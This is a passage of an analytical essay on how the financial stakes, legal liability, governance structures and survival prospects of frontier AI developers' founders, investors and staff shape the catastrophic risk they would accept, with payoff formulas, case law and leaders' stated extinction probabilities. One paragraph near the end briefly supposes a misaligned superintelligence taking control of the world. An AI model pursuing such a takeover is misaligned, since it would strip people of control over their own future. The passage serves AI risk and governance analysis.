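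The assumption may not fit people who start AI companies, who are probably less risk-averse than most people and may care more about influence than money. The founders have also made non-binding pledges to give away 80 percent of their shares. If a founder cared only about the 20 percent they planned to keep, the limit would be about 3 percent.

An employee with stock options can buy shares at a fixed price. If that price is $50 and the share price is $100, the option is worth $50 if used today. It gains $10 if the bet succeeds and loses $50 if the bet fails, while a share gains $10 or loses $100. The employee would therefore accept up to a 16.7 percent chance of failure. Nearly all of the 9.5 million shares that Financial Express lists for Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, are options. He joined in 2024, when the company was worth far less, so his fixed price is probably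 low and his options behave almost like ordinary shares. Options that the company grants now, at today's price, would encourage more risk.

Venture capital fund managers have a similar payoff, since they typically receive about a fifth of the profits but do not have to cover losses. If a fund's only investment has doubled in value, its manager accepts a risk of up to 16.7 percent, the same as the employee. In a fund with many other profits, a loss on one company offsets gains on others, which brings the limit back towards 9.1 percent. Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital is on Anthropic's board but has no Anthropic shares in her own name.

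An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, so its investors lose money when a disaster damages the rest of the economy. If $2 trillion of the $5 trillion in harm fell on other companies in the fund, its investors would accept the bet only if the probability of disaster were below 3.2 percent.

| Who decides | Highest chance of harm they accept |
|---|---|
| Society | 2.0% |
| Founder with nearly all their wealth in the firm | 2.1% |
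| Index fund investor | 3.2% |
| Founder who has sold half their shares | 6.6% |
| Ordinary shareholder | 9.1% |
| Employee with options at half the share price | 16.7% |

In the $16 trillion disaster, if a quarter of the loss fell on other listed companies, shareholders who owned the whole market would lose $4 trillion on those companies and $1.5 trillion on Anthropic. Their combined loss would be 34 percent of the total cost, compared with 9.4 percent for Anthropic's shares alone. Anthropic could be eligible for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, according to The Tech Portal, and funds that track the index would then have to buy its shares. But these funds won't have enough votes to control the company.

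### Evidence that owners' liability changes behavior

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court made it harder to make parent companies pay for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Some federal appeals courts had held a parent liable if it controlled an insolvent subsidiary, or merely had the power to. The Supreme Court limited this kind of liability to parents that directly operated the polluting plant.

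Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in regions where the ruling changed the law with plants in regions that already had the narrower rule. They also made this comparison among plants with the same parent and among plants that used the same chemicals. Over the next five years, ground pollution rose 5 to 9 percent more at plants whose parents gained protection from the ruling. Those plants also made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Akey and Appel found no clear change in output or employment, so the plants seem to have polluted more because they took less care.

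The change was largest at subsidiaries in weak financial condition, whose parents gained the most from the protection. It was also larger at companies whose pay packages gave executives more to gain from a volatile share price, as stock options do. Akey and Appel advise caution about these comparisons because the plants also differed in other ways. In a more recent study of chemical companies, described in the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*, one extra layer of subsidiaries was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions. This evidence is weaker because companies with dirtier businesses may choose to have more layers.

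Evidence about managers' own wealth comes from banks in nineteenth-century New England. Under the old marriage laws, a banker's creditors could often take property that his wife had brought to the marriage. New laws protected her property, but only for couples who married afterwards. Two bankers in the same job could therefore have different amounts of family wealth at risk.

In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) found that banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more and were slower to admit losses. These banks also made more risky and fraudulent loans, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most. *Extended Liability at Early American Banks* examines double liability, a rule that made shareholders pay in more money after a bank failed. Where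 the rule applied, bank ownership was concentrated among fewer people with larger stakes, and banks in New York and Pennsylvania changed how much they borrowed.

The polluters and the bankers responded to losses they could easily imagine, because cleanup bills and bank failures were familiar events. An AI catastrophe is unfamiliar, so the same amount of personal liability might affect an AI developer's leaders less.

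### Proposals to make owners pay more

*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) proposed that when a company cannot pay all the damages for an accident, its shareholders should pay the rest. Accident victims, unlike lenders, never agreed to deal with the company. Each shareholder would owe only a part of the bill proportional to their holding, so investors would not have to worry about how rich the other shareholders were and could still trade shares freely. Hansmann and Kraakman argued that companies could therefore still raise money from strangers, which is the usual reason given for limited liability. The price of a dangerous company's shares would fall to reflect the harm it might do.

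Suppose shareholders had unlimited liability, and Anthropic owed $3.4 trillion after a disaster but could pay only $300 billion. Someone whose shares had been worth $10,000 would lose them and owe about $21,000 more. Amazon and Google, whose stakes were each worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, would each owe more than $200 billion. In the bet above, unlimited liability would lower the shareholders' limit from 9.1 percent to society's 2.0 percent, provided they could all pay.

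The main objections to the rule concern enforcement. Joseph Grundfest argued in 1992 that capital markets would defeat it, because investors beyond the reach of American courts would pay more for the shares. Janet Cooper Alexander pointed out that collecting from shareholders in many different states would be difficult. Hansmann and Kraakman answered both critics, but no large economy has adopted their rule for ordinary companies. Another defense of limited liability is that large companies seldom leave accident victims unpaid. That is reassuring for ordinary accidents, but it is weak evidence about a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

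In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki proposes holding whoever controls a company liable, instead of all its shareholders. Liability would fall on those in control at the time of the wrongful act, even if they owned no shares, and victims could usually bring one lawsuit instead of thousands. A founder could not escape liability by selling shares before the harm appeared, which matters if a model causes damage years after its release. The rule would also make Alphabet liable for Google DeepMind's wrongful acts.

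At Anthropic, however, controller liability would raise little money. The founders' wealth is mostly in Anthropic shares, which the disaster would make worthless. The seven founders' share sales in the offering come to about $2 billion in cash. The rule would have more effect on a controller with large investments elsewhere, such as Elon Musk, who also owns a large part of Tesla.

### Who owns and controls the developers

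At each of the five developers in the table, a small group's share of control is far larger than its share of the company's value.

| Developer | Who has control | Leader's own stake |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Sam Altman had no direct shares after the 2025 restructuring |
| Anthropic | Seven founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | About 1.3% for each founder, worth $23 billion |
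| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes | Demis Hassabis runs the lab but has no control of Alphabet |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | Roughly 40% of SpaceX, worth about $700 billion |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes | About 13% of the shares |

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and the OpenAI Foundation kept control, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. Microsoft afterward held about 27 percent of the shares and the Foundation about 26 percent. Both stakes have probably shrunk, because the investors who put in $122 billion in March 2026 received about 14 percent of the company. OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft prospectus in June, and a public version would show whether Altman has since received shares.

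Without shares, Altman would neither gain nor lose money directly from changes in OpenAI's value, even if it fell to zero, so his position, reputation and investments in other companies would influence him more than OpenAI's share price.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and went public in June at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion. Musk owned roughly 40 percent of SpaceX before the offering. If he still owns that much, he could lose about $700 billion in the $16 trillion disaster, or 4.4 percent of its cost. That is about thirty times the share an Anthropic founder would bear. But SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses might keep much of their value after a disaster at xAI, so his loss could be much smaller.

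Anthropic separates voting power from rights to profits most clearly. Its seven founders jointly hold one Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters but no right to profits, and four of them can decide how to use it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one Class T share, which also carries no right to profits, and elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the Trust.

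Together, the seven founders own about 9 percent of Anthropic. According to Mint, each can sell or give away 98 percent of the shares they had at the offering and keep their vote in the Class F share. They would then own about 0.2 percent of the company and still have most of the votes. If they kept the money from those sales, their limit in the bet would rise to about 9 percent. Most of them cannot do this soon, because the founders have agreed not to sell more shares for up to a year. Other employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day.

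If the group has fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F share disappears and the founders' control ends (International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*).

Anthropic's outside directors have much less at stake. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, has shares worth about $17 million. Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, had shares worth about $0.9 million before the offering. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. None of these people would gain much from an early release, so they are better placed than a manager with options to refuse one, if they learn about the danger in time.

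### Must directors count outsiders' losses?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* says this structure requires Anthropic to balance these interests, while The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* says it formally allows Anthropic's leaders to do so.

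In practice it mostly permits directors to consider other people's losses, rather than forcing them to. Delaware law sets no weight for each interest, so directors could value a stranger's loss at one cent on the dollar and probably still comply. People whom the company harms cannot sue over how directors balance these interests. In a listed company, only shareholders with at least 2 percent of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, can do so. Courts also accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest.

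The permission has some value because directors of a public benefit corporation could turn down the bet at a 5 percent chance of harm, even though it is worth $45 billion to shareholders, and openly cite the danger to outsiders. Directors of an ordinary company could usually refuse too, but they would be safer saying that a disaster would hurt the company in the long run. Anthropic tells investors that its structure may lead to decisions against their financial interests, even in the long term.

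OpenAI has a stricter rule for safety. Under terms it agreed with Delaware's attorney general in 2025, its directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions, and the Foundation's safety committee can stop a release. On paper, this comes closest to requiring a developer to count everyone's losses. But the directors still judge what the mission requires, and OpenAI could argue that releasing a model early serves the mission.

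OpenAI's history gives reason to doubt that nonprofit control works under pressure. In November 2023 its nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. Many employees were about to sell shares at a high price, although they also had other reasons to support him. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, now has a large financial stake in the company too, since its shares fund its charitable work.

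Anthropic's trust has not faced a similar public test. It can replace most of the directors but cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei (NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). In thezvi, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and he thinks the trustees are better suited to ensuring good corporate governance than AI safety. On the day of Anthropic's IPO, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Shareholders could not easily punish him for keeping this promise, and outsiders could not enforce it.

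Meta, an ordinary company, held back a model in 2026, as OpenAI did, so the delays that year do not settle whether these structures make developers more careful.

### What managers risk personally

Managers can be sued for harm they personally caused, for example by ordering staff to hide a dangerous test result. Victims would usually sue the company first, because it has more money and suing it would not require proving which manager did what.

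Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to supervise the company. Delaware courts require shareholders to show that the directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real attempt to monitor a serious risk or by knowingly ignoring warnings. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court allowed a suit against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The shareholders alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A frontier developer's board that never discussed catastrophic risk would be in a similar position, but a board that received regular safety reports and misjudged the risk would probably win.

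These suits recover the company's losses, not the victims', and directors rarely pay personally. Boeing's directors settled a suit over the crashes of two 737 MAX aircraft for $237.5 million in 2021, and their insurers paid all of it. Companies normally promise to cover their managers' legal costs, and they buy directors' and officers' insurance for claims that the company cannot pay or is not allowed to pay. This insurance can protect managers even after the company goes bankrupt. But it usually excludes fraud and deliberate wrongdoing once a court has established them, and a very large judgment could exceed the policy's limit.

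After the 2008 financial crisis, Hill and Painter proposed making the highest-paid bankers personally liable for part of their bank's debts. They observed that paying bankers in stock had not prevented excessive risk-taking and might have caused some of it. Applied to AI, the proposal would also put at risk money that managers had already taken out of the company, such as $50 million from an earlier sale of shares.

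Neither the company nor an insurer can serve a manager's prison sentence. Stewart Parnell, who ran the Peanut Corporation of America, was sentenced to 28 years in 2015 for knowingly shipping food contaminated with salmonella, in an outbreak linked to nine deaths. Prosecutors had emails that showed what he knew. For most crimes, they must prove knowledge or recklessness, which is much harder when a manager relied on reports from a large safety team.

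The law does sometimes punish managers personally. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to fix the problem. He was fined $250. That rule applies to food and drugs, and no similar federal law covers frontier AI. California's 2025 law on frontier models imposes civil fines of up to $1 million per violation on developers, but no criminal penalties on their managers.

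Chief executives have seldom served long prison terms over large industrial disasters. After an explosion killed 29 miners, Don Blankenship, who ran the coal company Massey Energy, served a year for conspiring to violate safety rules. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a 2018 wildfire and paid a fine of about $3.5 million, but prosecutors charged none of its executives. The leader of an AI developer could face fraud charges for concealing a known danger, but might commit no crime by disclosing it and releasing the model anyway.

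## What leaders and staff lose if a catastrophe kills them too

Human extinction would kill every founder, investor and engineer along with everyone else. A leader's or employee's survival stake is what they would personally lose by dying in the catastrophe. Insurance can't undo this loss, though it can pay an executive's damages. If this stake is large enough, even a completely selfish leader might be about as careful as society would want.

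### One life among eight billion

Matthew Barnett argued in his comment on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* that extinction would kill a developer's own leaders and staff, unlike a factory's waste, which can harm only people downstream. If he is right that labs press ahead because their forecasts differ from their critics', taxing developers for the risk would do less good than finding out how large the risk is.

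Measured in lives, however, a developer's staff bear only a tiny share of the loss from extinction. A developer with 8,200 employees employs one in a million of the world's 8.2 billion people. At $10 million each, the employees' lives are worth $82 billion, or six millionths of the $14 quadrillion loss from extinction. AI Impacts reasons that most of this loss falls on others, so anyone who risks humanity for private gain will take more risk than is best for society.

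That conclusion depends on the gain being private, because bearing a small share of the harm doesn't by itself make someone reckless. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a bridge that is starting to lift. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing all four people in the car. The driver's death is a quarter of the loss; on a bus carrying 50 people, it would be a fiftieth. In both vehicles the driver saves the same five minutes as each passenger, so if the jump is a bad bet for them, it is a bad bet for the driver too. A $10,000 bonus for arriving on time wouldn't change the driver's share of the deaths, but it might make the jump tempting to the driver.

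Barnett's argument therefore works only if leaders gain about as much from AI as everyone else does. Founders stand to gain far more money than the public, so we need to estimate how much extra risk they would take for that money.

### The risk a selfish person would accept

Consider someone who cares only about themselves. A year of life is worth v to them, and AI would add g to the value of each year but has a probability p of killing them at once. They gain on average if

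(1 − p) × (v + g) > v

so they accept any risk below

p = g / (v + g)

The formula includes neither the number of other people who would die nor the person's age. Age drops out because the person's remaining years multiply both sides.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) puts v, the value of a year of life, at about 6 years of consumption, since a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and average annual consumption is about $40,000. If each doubling of consumption is worth the same to a person, multiplying consumption by m adds ln(m) to the value of each year. Jones asks what risk a whole society should accept. The figures below are illustrative, apply his v to individuals, and do not appear in his paper.

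An average American whose income rises by half gains 0.41 a year and accepts a risk of up to 0.41/6.41, or 6.3 percent. If AI raised everybody's income by half, 6.3 percent would also be the best limit for a society of such people. A leader who starts with average wealth and becomes ten times richer gains 2.3 a year and accepts up to 28 percent. A leader who is already a hundred times richer than average has a more valuable life to lose (v is 10.6) and accepts up to 18 percent for the same tenfold increase.

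The distortion is therefore a factor of about three to four, even though the leader bears only one eight-billionth of the deaths. The eight billion cancels out because the leader also receives only a tiny part of AI's total benefits. The ratio depends little on v. With the $56,000 of yearly consumption that Jones uses in his 2025 paper, v would be about 4.5 and the three limits would be 8, 34 and 20 percent.

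A founder's shares are not an additional loss here, since v already includes whatever the money would buy.

Even slight concern for strangers reduces the distortion. Suppose the rich leader cares one-billionth as much about each stranger as about themselves. Together, 8.2 billion strangers then count for about eight times as much as the leader, and the limit falls from 18 to 8.6 percent. But people seldom multiply their concern by the number of lives at stake. The person in the AI Impacts example values humanity's entire future at less than ten times their own career.

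The formula also assumes the catastrophe happens immediately, so nobody has time to "get rich before they die," the cynical motive in If Anyone Builds It. If the catastrophe came ten years after the release, a leader with 40 years left would first have ten years of tenfold wealth, raising their limit from 18 to 24 percent. A leader with 20 years left would accept 36 percent. The average American's limit would also rise from 6.3 to 8.4 percent, so the delay increases the distortion mainly for older leaders.

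### When more money adds little

Someone with a hundred times the average wealth may hardly notice a further tenfold increase. Economists use a number, γ, to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, as above, each doubling of consumption is worth the same. At 2 or 3, the value falls faster, and even infinite consumption could not raise well-being above a fixed ceiling. With v at 6, an average American already has 86 percent of the highest possible well-being if γ is 2, and 92 percent if γ is 3.

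The table gives the highest risk of extinction each person would accept.

| Person and gain | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average American, income up by half | 6.3% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Average American, income up tenfold | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Engineer at 5 times the average, income tripled | 13% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Leader at 100 times the average, wealth up tenfold | 18% | 0.13% | 0.0008% |

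With γ at 2, the rich leader accepts a fortieth of the risk that the average American accepts, and so would refuse gambles that most people would want to take. Jones similarly points out that rich people in general have the least to gain from higher consumption and a lot to lose by dying.

His results for society depend on γ in the same way. In one version of his model, AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of extinction. Society should accept a risk of up to 35 percent if γ is close to 1, 4.9 percent if γ is 2 and 1.9 percent if γ is 3. If AI brought infinite consumption immediately, the limits for γ of 2 and 3 would rise only to 7.1 and 2.6 percent.

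Ordinary economic growth weakens the case for taking risks with AI, because people would become richer anyway. Jones's simplest model assumes that the economy stops growing when society turns AI off. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden 2024), which summarizes and extends Jones's paper, adds 2 percent growth without AI. In the case that changes most, the best length of time to run a risky AI falls from 37 years to 15.

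These formulas fit poor people badly. With γ at 2, they give a negative value to the life of anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that and plainly want to stay alive. The table is therefore more useful for comparing a leader with an average American than with the average person in the world.

Many economists consider γ above 1 realistic. If they are right, rich leaders should be among the most cautious people in the industry, but they don't appear to be. They may think a catastrophe is unlikely, or that a rival would cause one anyway. They may also want something other than money.

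### Power, fame and children

The Anthropic founders' pledges to give away most of their shares suggest that personal consumption is not their main goal. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, names "glory, profit, influence" as reasons some people might want to hurry. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, suspects that glory and ambition motivate Dario Amodei more than commercial incentives do. This is a guess about another person's mind, and Häggström warns in his 2025 paper that such guesses can be uncharitable.

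The formula can include fame and power. A leader who expected every remaining year of life to be 25 percent more valuable after leading the company that built superintelligence would accept up to a 20 percent risk of dying. If those years would be 10 percent more valuable, the limit would be 9 percent. These limits do not depend on how much the leader enjoys extra money. Fame and power also increase the distortion more than growth or new medicines do, because only a few people can have them.

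Extinction would also destroy a leader's fame, since nobody would be left to remember them. Someone who hopes to be remembered for centuries therefore loses more in an extinction than in an ordinary death. That hope gives them a reason to avoid causing extinction, though it also gives them a reason to build the technology.

Children can raise the stake much more. A leader who has two children and values each child's life as highly as their own has three lives to lose. If the children will be rich anyway and gain nothing more from AI, the rich leader's limit with γ at 1 falls from 18 percent to just under 7 percent, close to the average American's, but it stays at 18 percent if each child gains as much as the parent.

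Family ties can also be a reason to hurry. Bostrom notes that an old person might want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, while a younger person might want an earlier one for their elderly parents. He expects the two effects to roughly cancel across the population, but they may not for any particular leader.

### The prospect of a longer life

Longer lives change the calculation more than higher incomes do. In Jones's model, if AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, society's limit rises from 4.9 to 29 percent when γ is 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent when γ is 3. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. For a selfish person, dying of cancer and dying because of AI are equally bad, so a lower chance of one can make up for a higher chance of the other.

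Bostrom takes the argument further. He compares superintelligence with risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, the condition being old age. If quality of life stays the same, a person's life expectancy rises as long as the risk is below

1 − (years left without AI / years left with it)

The average person has about 40 years left to live. If AI led to medicine that kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 more years on average. Developing AI would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing them was below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, that chance would have to be below 33 percent.

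Most of the 1,400 years lie centuries away, and many people would not value them as much as the next ten. Elsewhere in his paper, Bostrom discounts future years by 3 percent a year, which would lower the limit here from 97 to 44 percent. He also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, although that bet breaks even in his simple formula. Häggström believes most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of dying in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, but his guess is probably closer to the truth than 97 percent.

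If AI lengthened lives, the leader's interests would be closer to the public's, provided that everyone could get the new treatments. If it added 20 years to the 40 that each has left, along with the same money gains as before, the rich leader with γ at 1 would accept a 45 percent risk and the average American would accept 38 percent. The distortion would be only 1.2, but both would accept an extremely dangerous project.

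If AI can extend life, the risk a person would accept also depends on age. For 20 extra years, an 80-year-old with eight years left would accept a 71 percent risk of death, while a child with 75 years left would accept 21 percent. Sam Altman is 41, Dario Amodei is 43 and Demis Hassabis is 50, so they probably have close to the world average number of years left. An elderly investor might have much more reason to hurry AI development.

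### Waiting for a safer system

Someone who would accept a 30 percent risk rather than never have AI should still wait if the risk is falling quickly. Bostrom models this choice with a starting risk p₀ that safety work reduces at a rate r. The death rate is m₀ each year before superintelligence and m₁ after it. The wait that gives people now alive the most years on average is

t = (1/r) × ln(p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

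If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about eight months.

This answer depends heavily on Bostrom's estimate of the death rate during the wait. He sets m₀ at 2.5 percent a year, the constant rate that would give people 40 more years on average. But the 170,000 deaths a day he cites amount to only about 0.76 percent of the world's population a year, because death rates are low in youth and rise with age. With the actual rate, the formula gives a wait of about eleven years, or perhaps nine after allowing for the aging of people now alive. The selfish case for superintelligence therefore supports a much longer wait than his simplest timing model suggests.

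An individual who cares only about staying alive should wait another year if this lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than their own chance of dying that year. That chance is perhaps 0.2 percent for a healthy, wealthy 43-year-old and about 6 percent for an 80-year-old American man. Most leaders of AI companies would therefore live longest by waiting even for small safety improvements. If they hurry, fear of an early natural death is unlikely to be their main reason.

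Money creates a much larger distortion when the choice is when to release. Suppose a six-month delay would eliminate the risk. The average American would lose half a year of 50 percent higher income, and would accept a risk of only about 0.08 percent to avoid that. The rich leader expects to become ten times richer without the delay, but only nine times richer if customers leave for a rival during it. With γ at 1, the leader would accept a 0.8 percent risk, ten times as much as the average American.

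The leader's life is worth the same in this choice as in the choice about whether to build AI at all. The distortion is larger because the leader would be poorer for life after the delay, while everyone else would lose only six months of benefits. Getting medical advances sooner could reduce the distortion. If the release ended all deaths six months sooner, it would save up to 0.4 percent of the people now alive, and society could accept a risk of nearly 0.5 percent. A single model release would bring only a small part of that benefit.

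### People and preferences the calculation leaves out

AI will not make everybody 50 percent richer. A worker whose income stays the same and who gets no new medicine has no selfish reason to accept any risk of extinction. If AI doubled half of all incomes and left the rest unchanged, the average gain would still justify a 5.5 percent risk with γ at 1, but half the population would want no risk. A founder who died in the same catastrophe as these people would, unlike them, have benefited from AI first.

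Bostrom argues that people who are poor, old or sick should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. This is plausible if AI's benefits reach them. But new treatments often take years to reach poor countries, and someone who expects to wait decades for one gains little from an early launch.

Bostrom considers only people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. Binder also argues that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Without superintelligence, an individual will die of old age but humanity can continue, so humanity has more to lose.

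Including future people can raise the acceptable risk as well as lower it. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and γ at 2, putting more weight on the future lowers the maximum acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI leaves death rates unchanged. If AI halves death rates, the maximum rises from 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations would live longer too.

That result comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever. Future people could also benefit from a safer system that arrives later. If humanity survives another 10,000 years, it loses at most about a thousandth of the benefit by waiting ten years, so waiting would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper on future generations found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. A selfish leader would lose ten of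 perhaps 40 remaining years of benefits, and so would need a far larger reduction in risk to justify waiting.

Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 8,000 lives if one counts only people now alive, and 10 billion if one includes 10^16 possible future people. He now considers discussing future generations an impractical detour in the debate, because he thinks AI could kill everyone by 2030 and that this should be reason enough to act.

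He also warns against applying an acceptable level of risk to each model separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent risk of extinction from AI development as a whole. If every new model carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

Lack of consent is a separate objection, because a gamble can be good for someone who never agreed to it. The taxi driver asks the passengers before attempting the jump, but Häggström points out that Altman has asked few or none of the other eight billion people whose lives may be at risk. A doctor needs a patient's permission even when the operation would clearly help, and the doctor's willingness to undergo the same operation does not replace that permission.

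Häggström accepts that giving every person a veto would block nearly all large projects. In 2025 he proposed seeking consent through elections in which AI risk was a central issue that voters understood. In his reply to Bostrom he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. No institution exists that could hold such a vote, and a majority could still impose the risk on people who expected no benefit. But the proposal addresses the lack of consent, which no change in leaders' incentives can fix.

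Manhattan Project scientists also faced a possible catastrophe that would have killed them along with everyone else. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some of the project's physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them examined the problem and concluded that this was very unlikely, though their report, dated 1946, called further work on the question "highly desirable." The risk to their own lives may have helped prompt the check, but it did not make the scientists wait for certainty, and they did not ask the public.

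### Disasters that leaders would survive

In Jones's model, a 10 percent chance of extinction is equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. A selfish person with an average chance of dying would be indifferent between the two. A rich leader might prefer the certain death of 10 percent, because wealth can buy medical care, isolation and a place far from the danger. Mark Zuckerberg's estate in Hawaii, for example, includes an underground shelter, which he has compared to a basement.

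In the formula, the leader's limit is inversely proportional to their own chance of dying if the catastrophe happens. Consider a catastrophe that would kill half of humanity, with the gains from the earlier example and γ at 1:

| Person | Chance of dying in the catastrophe | Highest probability of catastrophe they accept |
|---|---|---|
| Average American | 50% | 13% |
| Rich leader with no protection | 50% | 36% |
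| Rich leader with some protection | 25% | 71% |
| Rich leader with good protection | Below 18% | 100% |

The table includes only the loss of the leader's life. A catastrophe on this scale would also destroy most of the leader's wealth, and perhaps kill their friends and destroy the society they live in. Few people would therefore accept the probabilities in the last two rows. But much of the restraint would have to come from these other losses. If the leader is protected against dying, the distortion increases from about 3 to between 5 and 8.

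The survival stake is tiny for the $16 trillion disaster. The 625,000 early deaths in Cutler and Summers's estimate are about 0.2 percent of the US population. By the same method as before, a leader who spends $4 million a year would value their own life at about $1.7 billion. A 0.2 percent chance of death is therefore equivalent to losing about $3 million, compared with the $23 billion in shares that an Anthropic founder might lose. The stake would be even smaller for a healthy leader in their forties, because most people who died of COVID-19 were much older.

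A shelter would help less if AI systems took control of the world and were determined to kill everybody. But Bostrom considers it far from certain that launching a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, would kill everyone. A leader who expects people to survive a takeover has a smaller survival stake than one who expects extinction, but would still lose their company and influence. If AI instead gave a few people lasting control over everyone else, a developer's leader might be one of them, and would then have a selfish reason to want an outcome that most people would consider a catastrophe.

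In most of these cases, an engineer with a few million dollars of equity would have less protection than a founder. Staff would be nearly as likely to die as the public, but they have less say over the release date than the people who could best afford to escape.

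## How likely leaders and staff say a catastrophe is

The prospect of dying in a catastrophe restrains a developer's leaders only to the extent that they believe one could happen. Several leaders and a few staff have spoken publicly about how likely they think one is.

### What they have said

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives." His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment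 for superintelligence," according to The State of AI.

The table compares his estimate with statements by the leaders of the main developers. Most of the statements come from a collection by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Mark Zuckerberg's comes from *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete.

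| Speaker | Event and probability | Time span | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | None given | 2025 | Axios |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 10–20% that AI "goes bad" | None given | October 2024 | Future of Life Institute |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No number; the singularity will feel "impressive but manageable" | – | 2025 | Future of Life Institute |
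| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | No number; AI "could also be terribly destructive" | – | 2025 | Future of Life Institute |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | No number; AI "can and should be regulated" | – | 2025 | Future of Life Institute |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | No number; "The biggest risk could be missing out" | – | February 2025 | Future of Life Institute |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | No number; upcoming systems are not "in the ballpark" of existential risks | About a year | April 2024 | Obsolete |
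| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% for human extinction | Ten years | September 2026 | Axios |

Only Hubinger gives an event, a probability and a period. Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Legg all signed a 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but someone who put the risk at 1 percent could also have signed it. In a 2011 interview, Legg said the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and that he didn't think anyone had a good estimate.

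The event an estimate refers to can also change when other people repeat the number. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives Amodei's estimate as a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity. That range seems to come from a 2023 podcast, where Amodei spoke of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization. That description would also cover a lasting dictatorship, which most people could survive.

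In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about AI extinction risk, sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at OpenAI, DeepMind and several research groups. The 44 who answered gave a median chance of 30 percent that AI systems not doing what their operators intended would make the future drastically worse than it could have been. People who choose to work on AI risk, including Hubinger, are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the median for a whole lab would likely be lower.

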